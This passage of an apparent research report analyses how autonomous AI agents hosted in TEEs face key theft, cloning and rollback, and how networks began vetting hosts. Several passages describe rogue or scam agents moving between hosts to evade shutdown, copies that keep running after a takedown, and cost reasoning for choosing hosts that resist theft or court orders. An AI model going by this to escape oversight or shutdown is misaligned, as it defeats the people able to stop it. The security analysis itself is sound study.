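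If 2% of hosts are dishonest, the chance that 20 hosts are all honest is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. That leaves a 33% chance that at least one of them steals the secret. With 100 hosts, the chance is 87%.

| Hosts holding the secret | 0.5% dishonest | 2% dishonest | 5% dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% | 99% |

Nobody has measured the share of dishonest hosts, so these percentages are only examples. Secret Network's 2022 estimate counted vulnerable machines, not dishonest owners. The calculation also assumes that every dishonest host can break its TEE, that no honest host leaks anything by accident, and that the agent picks its hosts independently. The last assumption is doubtful. A thief can charge less than an honest operator because stolen wallets add to the income, so an agent seeking the lowest price may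 meet more thieves than average. But 20 machines owned by one honest company carry much less risk than 20 machines owned by different strangers.

The risk also accumulates when an agent uses hosts one after another. An agent that moves to a new host every week, taking its wallet key along, uses 52 hosts in a year. If each host has a 2% chance of being run by a thief, the agent has a 65% chance of meeting at least one. Frequent moves could help a rogue agent evade people trying to shut it down, but each move gives another operator a chance to steal its keys.

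### Separate keys and split keys

The simplest remedy is to give each host its own wallet. If an agent splits $10,000 evenly among 100 hosts and two are dishonest, it loses $200, whereas with one shared key it can lose everything. Separate wallets require more transaction fees and more bookkeeping, and a host that needs $150 has to wait for a transfer. Somebody also has to keep the main reserve somewhere safer than these hosts.

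Encrypting each host's copy of the weights with a different key does little to protect them, because every copy decrypts to the same model and a thief needs only one. The service that creates the keys is another weak point if it derives them all from one root secret. SCRT Labs plans to run a node for dstack's key management service and expects this to add decentralization and redundancy. The node would make the service harder to shut down, but if it holds the full root secret, it would also give a thief another machine to attack.

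Several hosts can instead each hold a share of a wallet key and produce signatures together, so that no host ever holds the whole key. Suppose there are five hosts and any three can sign. If 2% of hosts are dishonest and the five are independent, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 0.008%, or 1 in 13,000. If each of the five held a full copy of the key, the chance of theft would be about 10%.

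Splitting the key also has drawbacks. Every payment has to wait for three machines to exchange messages, and if three of the five disappear, the money is locked up for good. Operators on permissionless networks can also join under several names, so three apparently independent hosts may have one owner. A thief with a forged quote could pose as the agent and ask the hosts for a signature without stealing any shares, so the hosts would need their own rules, such as a daily spending limit.

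Doing the same for a large model would take far more work. A signature is a short calculation, but a model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 billion multiplications for each token, and the hosts would have to do them jointly without revealing the weights to one another.

SCRT Labs is considering splitting the consensus seed so that each node stores only part of it on disk. According to its roadmap, this would make attacks on stored files harder but would not fully protect against WireTap or TEE.fail. That is probably because an enclave would still have to combine the parts in memory to decrypt anything.

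Secret Network already shares control over emergency upgrades. According to *Secret Network v 1.18*, a forum post about an earlier release, an old enclave exports its keys to new software only after 11 of 25 named validators have signed the new version's measurement. This makes it harder for a few people to install malicious software, but it doesn't protect against a host that taps its own memory, because each enclave still holds the whole seed.

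### Thefts outside the laboratory

All the thefts described so far were demonstrations by researchers. SCRT Labs knew of no malicious use of the 2022 flaw before the repair, and Phala found no evidence that anyone had exploited the dstack weaknesses it fixed. This is only mildly reassuring, because a host can copy a key without changing anything on the machine, and the owner of an emptied wallet may have no way to tell whether the key leaked from the host, from a developer's laptop or through a bug in the agent.

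In June 2026, an attacker stole from Secret Network without breaking a TEE. The Defiant's *Secret Network's Axelar Bridge Drained $4.67M via Infinite-Mint Flaw* reports that the attacker exploited a years-old flaw in a contract on the network's bridge to Axelar, a system that connects blockchains. This let the attacker create unbacked tokens and exchange them for real assets worth $4.67 million.

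The network's secrecy helped hide the theft for a week. *Secret Network’s $4.67M Bridge Heist Started With One Missing Check* explains that Secret encrypts balances by default, so nobody could see on the blockchain that the backing was gone. The theft was discovered only when a transfer failed because the account meant to fund it was empty.

SCRT Labs then withdrew from the network. *Upcoming Secret Network 1.26 Upgrade* (2026), a forum post from August, announces that the core developers' support will end on September 1 and that a vote will be held on letting the community continue without them. According to ThreatCluster's *Secret Network Migrates to Arbitrum After $4.7M AI-Driven Hack*, a summary of a news report, SCRT Labs cited the growing risk of AI-assisted attacks as a main reason for moving its coin to another blockchain. Agents that keep money in contracts face the same risk, even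 if their hosts are honest.

### A copy that keeps running

An operator who breaks into a trading agent may earn more by reading its plans every day and trading ahead of it than by emptying its wallet. The operator could also copy the whole agent, including its instructions, memory and account passwords, and run it elsewhere for a different purpose.

Some kinds of copying do not require breaking the TEE. The slides for *The Forking Way* (2025), a study of TEE-based blockchains, describe how a host can use its control of a protected program's storage and network connections to clone the program or roll it back by returning an older version of its saved data. The researchers found such weaknesses in three working platforms, including Phala and Secret Network.

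For example, the invoice program might keep an encrypted list on the host's disk of the bills it has paid. The operator saves a copy of the list, lets the program pay a bill, then restarts it with the old copy. The bill isn't on that list, so the program pays it again, and the operator profits if they sent the bill. The operator can do this without learning the wallet key. The program could prevent the second payment by checking the blockchain for its past payments before making a new one.

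A copy made with stolen keys is harder to stop. If an operator copied the scammer's agent, replaced its wallet address and ran it on an ordinary computer, victims would start paying the operator instead. Police who persuaded the first host to switch off its machine would stop only the original. The key management service could withhold the keys, but the copy already has them. The companies that provide the copy's accounts could still close them, but the operator could open new ones and continue with the same instructions and the same notes on its victims.

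## Proof of Cloud: networks that began to vet their hosts

Researchers used WireTap and TEE.fail to forge a machine's credentials, which meant a valid attestation quote could come from a server with no protection. Intel and AMD would not repair the weakness, so networks that kept secrets on strangers' machines began to check where each machine was and who could physically open it.

### Closing the door to strangers

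The WireTap researchers advised networks to stop accepting "arbitrary entities" as trusted nodes and to require some further permission. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Ritual engineer's June 2026 survey, found that every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards.

BuilderNet, which assembles Ethereum blocks, already had such controls. Flashbots, which works on BuilderNet, wrote that BuilderNet's operators need permission to join and may run nodes only in approved clouds. Each node must pass attestation and connect from an IP address on a list. The TEE.fail team had forged quotes for a BuilderNet machine in a laboratory, and Flashbots replied that a forged quote alone would not have got them into the live network. That is a fair defense, but it depends on BuilderNet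 restricting who can join.

Phala responded to WireTap by shutting down all its SGX machines and using only TDX and Nvidia's confidential GPUs. Phala said miners with SGX hardware could no longer join. A fixed group of "gatekeepers" held the old network's master key, and the group had admitted no new members since the network began. In October 2025, Phala said its machines were at OVH and other professionally managed data centers with biometric locks and video surveillance.

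The survey's finding covers only networks that responded publicly, and the survey doesn't discuss Targon or Chutes. It also describes a group of projects that may still be exposed. Automata's smart contracts on 11 blockchains check Intel quotes for other projects, and the TEE.fail team got a forged quote past Automata's test deployment. Any project that admits machines based on that check alone has the same weakness. Several of Automata's users add their own checks. ElizaOS, the framework that Spore.fun's agents ran on, relies on Automata.

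### Companies that vouch for one another's servers

On October 28, 2025, the day TEE.fail became public, Secret Network announced Proof of Cloud, a group of TEE projects that check where one another's servers are. It named Phala, Near, Oasis and Nillion as partners. A later list in iExec's *Proof of Cloud* leaves out Near and adds Automata, Primus, zkP2P, Flashbots, zkVerify, Aleph Cloud and iExec itself.

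The alliance's plan has three levels:

- At Level 1, human witnesses confirm that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control.
- At Level 2, a security chip in the data center would supply cryptographic evidence of the machine's location.
- At Level 3, the alliance would monitor machines continuously.

Only Level 1 was working in June 2026. Witnesses have to check each processor separately, which the Ritual engineer considers impractical for large networks.

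The first ceremony took place in November 2025 at Devconnect, a gathering of Ethereum developers. zkVerify (2025) reports that Phala's co-founders, Secret Network's chief executive and zkVerify attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, with a sixth to follow. The participants ran scripts prepared in advance, sent the machines random challenges and checked the TDX quotes as they arrived. They then compared hashes of their results and exchanged files for a later audit. These steps can establish that a given processor answered the challenges, but zkVerify does not describe anyone opening a server to look for an interposer.

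Proof of Cloud Alliance's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server* describes software that customers can use to check a machine. The server takes a submitted quote, checks its signature and extracts the processor's identification number. It then looks for that number on lists of approved and revoked machines. If the machine passes, the server issues a signed token with the machine's number and the time. Several members can be required to sign together, so that no company can issue a token alone. The revocation list is part of the server's software, so blocking a machine seems to require a new version.

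The alliance also planned a public registry that nobody could secretly rewrite. According to the June survey, people could submit quotes on the alliance's website to be checked, but could not yet search the registry.

Critics object that a list of approved machines cannot show that nobody tampered with a machine at the factory, in transit or during maintenance, and that the companies compiling the list earn money from the machines on it. One critic reported that a participant in a Phala video about TEE.fail was surprised to find hardware from their own garage on the list, apparently because whoever compiled it considered them a reliable long-term provider. This is a single second-hand report, but if it is true, customers who took a listing as assurance about the building were relying on the provider's reputation instead.

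Even an honest inspection cannot prevent forgery if the owner has already copied the processor's key, because quotes forged with that key will carry the approved processor's number and pass the check. The list still helps, because a key stolen from an unlisted server becomes useless. An attacker needs access to an approved machine, which is much harder to get than a second-hand server.

### Evidence from the data center's own chip

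Level 2 relies on Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a method that Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, developed at Flashbots and the Technical University of Munich. It uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software a server starts and can sign those records. On a server that a customer rents whole, it works as follows:

1. As the server starts, the processor measures the firmware and the host's operating system and stores the hashes in the TPM.
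2. The TPM creates a signing key and locks it to those hashes. The key works only if the host has started the approved software.
3. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its own quote.
4. The customer sends fresh random numbers and receives two signed answers, one from the Intel processor and one from the TPM. The customer checks that both refer to the same key and that their records of the startup agree.

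The cloud company issues the TPM's certificate, which identifies the company as the server's owner. Suppose an operator runs the invoice program on a TDX server at home and forwards the TPM's part of the check to a rented server at Google. The quote from the home server would contain the hash of a different TPM key, so the two answers would not match. Forwarding would also add a delay the customer could measure.

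An operator with a stolen Intel key could write the correct hash into a forged quote, but would still need a matching signature from a TPM in an approved data center. Rezabek and colleagues trust the cloud company not to help, assuming it would lose more in reputation than it could gain from an attack.

The prototype runs on Google's TDX servers. AMD's attestation reports lack some of the startup records that the method needs. The method would also require cloud companies to give customers access to the TPM. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* predicts that some will refuse, because providing access adds work and may reveal details they prefer to hide. On Google Cloud, Phala already uses dstack to check both Intel's quote and a virtual TPM that Google manages.

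### A signed statement of ownership

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is simpler. Each Intel quote includes the server's identification number. The owner, or someone acting on their behalf, signs a statement that the server with this number belongs to a named company. A customer who receives a quote looks for a statement with the same number.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out the format and leaves customers to decide whose signatures to trust. A small hosting company can therefore vouch for its servers on the same terms as Google, but so can the owner of a server in a garage. A signed statement is useful only to a customer who recognizes the signer.

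The June survey called POE the most important near-term development but said Intel had not yet released the tools. It found no endorsements from OVH or OpenMetal, two companies that rent out suitable servers, and no equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP. By late July, Bronk and colleagues could cite open-source programs for creating and checking endorsements.

Stolen servers are a weak point. A server keeps its number until somebody performs a factory reset, and Intel's program makes endorsements valid for five years by default. In Bronk and colleagues' example, the endorsement runs from June 2, 2026 to June 2, 2031, so a thief who took the server in June 2027 could use the endorsement for four more years. The owner cannot cancel just one endorsement. Revoking the certificate behind its signature would also cancel every other endorsement that depends on that certificate. Flashbots adds that a dishonest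 data center could deliberately hand over endorsed servers without resetting them.

POE also does not cover the host's software. An operator who rents an endorsed server from OVH may control its hypervisor, and on an unpatched AMD machine that control was enough to carry out the StackWarp attack. DCEA was designed to address this by also measuring the host's software.

### Google's public list of hosts

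In 2026 Google began publishing a registry of its confidential hosts. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a customer takes the processor's number from a quote and looks it up in the registry. The entry gives the region ("us-central1" in Google's sample) and the date Google last renewed the host's attestation certificates (February 17, 2026, in the sample). The quote also contains a hash of the customer's project number, zone and machine number, so nobody can pass off another customer's quote as this machine's.

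A basement server running Google's firmware would fail this check because its processor would not be in the registry. Flashbots has added the registry lookup to its verification software, but Flashbots would prefer POE because any hosting company could use POE.

Verifying a server's location does not guarantee that data goes there. In the diversion attacks discovered at TU Dresden, the customer checks a legitimate server, which would also pass a location check, but the data goes elsewhere. SC Media reports that the attacks affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

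### Secret Network's semi-open rule

Secret Network stopped admitting new nodes after WireTap, then reopened. It announced that version 1.23.2 would accept machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud "without limitations", because Azure certifies that those machines run on its cloud. Owners of other machines had to win a vote. Secret Network's *Semi-Permissioned Model* describes this arrangement.

In one such case, a validator called SpaceStake needed approval for a new server after the network stopped supporting its old processor. Nexxarion gave the server's model, processor and machine number in *New Machine Approval for SpaceStake*, and said that the server had passed attestation. Voters could judge from this that a familiar validator had suitable hardware, but not whether anyone had attached a board to its memory. Under the network's instructions, applicants title their proposals with the name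 people already know them by, which encourages this reliance on reputation.

Sources disagree about whether Azure machines can still join freely. The June survey says they can, but a May version of Secret Network's *Adding an Azure node* says every machine, "including Azure", must be on the approved list. Secret Network's instructions are probably more reliable, since operators have to follow them. Its *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.25* then added support for machines that Proof of Cloud has validated. Further changes depend on the community now that SCRT Labs has withdrawn.

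### Is it still permissionless?

The survey's author counts a network as permissionless if anyone can obtain an endorsed attestation and take part, but accepts that a stricter definition would exclude such networks. A reader asked whether the advice amounted to "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" The author replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has physical possession of the server, and that an endorsement from a known data center addresses that problem.

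Another reader objected to the survey's claim that a network with an invitation list is not really decentralized. This reader argued that one person can join under many names if there is no filter, so a network whose members vote on newcomers might end up with more independent operators than one that admits everybody.

The disagreement is partly about whether a network should be open to any machine as well as any operator. Under these rules a stranger may still be able to become an operator by renting an approved machine, but cannot bring a server from home. According to the survey, Marlin Oyster lets operators join without permission but requires their machines to use Amazon's Nitro technology, which only Amazon can attest. Amazon also holds all the hardware. Restricting the hardware is the right choice for a customer worried about interposers, but it abandons the original idea of renting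 computers from people the customer has no reason to trust.

### A host that can receive a court order

If the scammer's agent runs on an approved machine and a victim has a quote from it, the victim can look up the processor's number and may learn which company holds the server. Google could presumably also match the hash in the quote to a customer's project. An agent that never shows a quote avoids this, though its IP address will often lead to the hosting company anyway.

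A company such as OVH can switch the server off, and it has an address for complaints, lawyers who read court orders and a business to protect. An anonymous operator could also switch the server off, but it may be unclear where to send the order, and the operator would lose income by obeying it.

The company still cannot read the agent, so it would have to judge a complaint from traffic, the customer's answer and any evidence the victim supplies. OVH's customer might also be Phala, which rents machines to many others. Unplugging a server could then cut off honest customers along with the scammer, whereas Phala is better placed to stop the scammer's program alone.

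The alliance's revocation list would not stop the scamming agent, because it blocks whole machines. Revoking the server would also block everyone else on it, and the agent could move to another approved server.

Vetting also benefits the scammer. The networks check who has physical possession of the hosts, not what customers run on them, and an operator without physical access cannot install an interposer to steal the scammer's wallet key. A harmful agent with a lot of money therefore has the same reason as the bicycle shop to choose a vetted host.

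### Secret legal demands

The company can receive secret orders as well as public ones. The Ritual engineer warns about national security letters, in which the US government demands records and forbids the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The company's lawyers can handle a legal demand quietly, whereas attaching a board to a server in a guarded data center would involve many people, any of whom might talk.

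The argument has two parts. The first is that the cloud company controls the hypervisor, firmware and network around a confidential machine, and a government might force it to change them to capture the customer's data. This is technically plausible. At startup, the host gives the guest tables describing the hardware, and these can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs. In an attack called BadAML, such a program reads and changes the guest's protected memory from inside. The company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. Google does not publish signed reference values for its tables, so a customer would have no official version to compare them with.

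The legal argument is weaker. The survey gives no example of a government forcing a cloud company to rewrite firmware to spy on a customer. It defines a national security letter as a demand for records, and rewriting firmware goes well beyond that, so it would presumably need a different kind of order.

The second part is speculation, as the author acknowledges. It assumes that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they sell, and that a government could demand them. The government could then use those keys to sign quotes for unprotected machines, much as a TEE.fail attacker can. The author argues that neither the cloud company's help nor the chipmaker's keys would be enough alone. This seems to underestimate what the cloud company could do alone, since the survey also says that Google could easily put a back door in any confidential machine through its firmware.

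Dionna Glaze, who worked on making Google's firmware more transparent before moving to Apple in 2025, argues instead, in a passage the survey quotes, that confidential computing exists for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". A cloud company would not order its staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy the business. That risk is a reason to expect such theft to be rare, but it is less reassuring about one targeted order that few employees know about.

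If secret access works, investigators could read the scammer's instructions without warning the scammer or breaking the hardware. A government could read the bicycle shop's records in the same way. Spreading an agent across several countries would prevent this only if the agent also split its secrets among them. Otherwise, access in one country would be enough.

### Hosts that nobody vets

An agent willing to risk theft can still find unvetted hosts in late 2026. Targon and Chutes check an operator's hardware and its attestation, but not who holds the hardware. Manifold, which runs Targon, knows the data centers that supply some of its machines, but a customer cannot assume that any particular machine comes from one of them. The agent would still need an account, which Manifold or Chutes could close.

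Darkbloom, a project of Eigen Labs, runs AI models on privately owned Macs. It could supply an agent with a model, but it offers weaker protection than a TEE because it relies on the Mac's operating system, not hardware memory encryption, to keep the owner out. The Ritual engineer compares this to trusting that nobody can break into a well-secured container from its host. Eigen Labs also runs the central coordinator, so the agent would again depend on one company.

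The owner of a harmful agent can avoid all these networks by running the agent on a server at home. Admission rules protect a network's customers from its hosts, and someone who owns both the agent and the machine doesn't need that protection.

An agent that rents may choose between vetted and unvetted hosts by comparing expected costs. Suppose an unvetted host is $10 cheaper for a month and has a 2% chance of stealing whatever is in the agent's wallet. With $200 in the wallet, the expected loss is $4, so the cheaper host is worth the risk. With $20,000, the expected loss is $400, and the agent should pay for the vetted host. Agents with large reserves or private weights have the strongest reason to use companies that can receive a court order. A cheap scam agent running an open model has much less to lose to theft and can stay with unvetted hosts.
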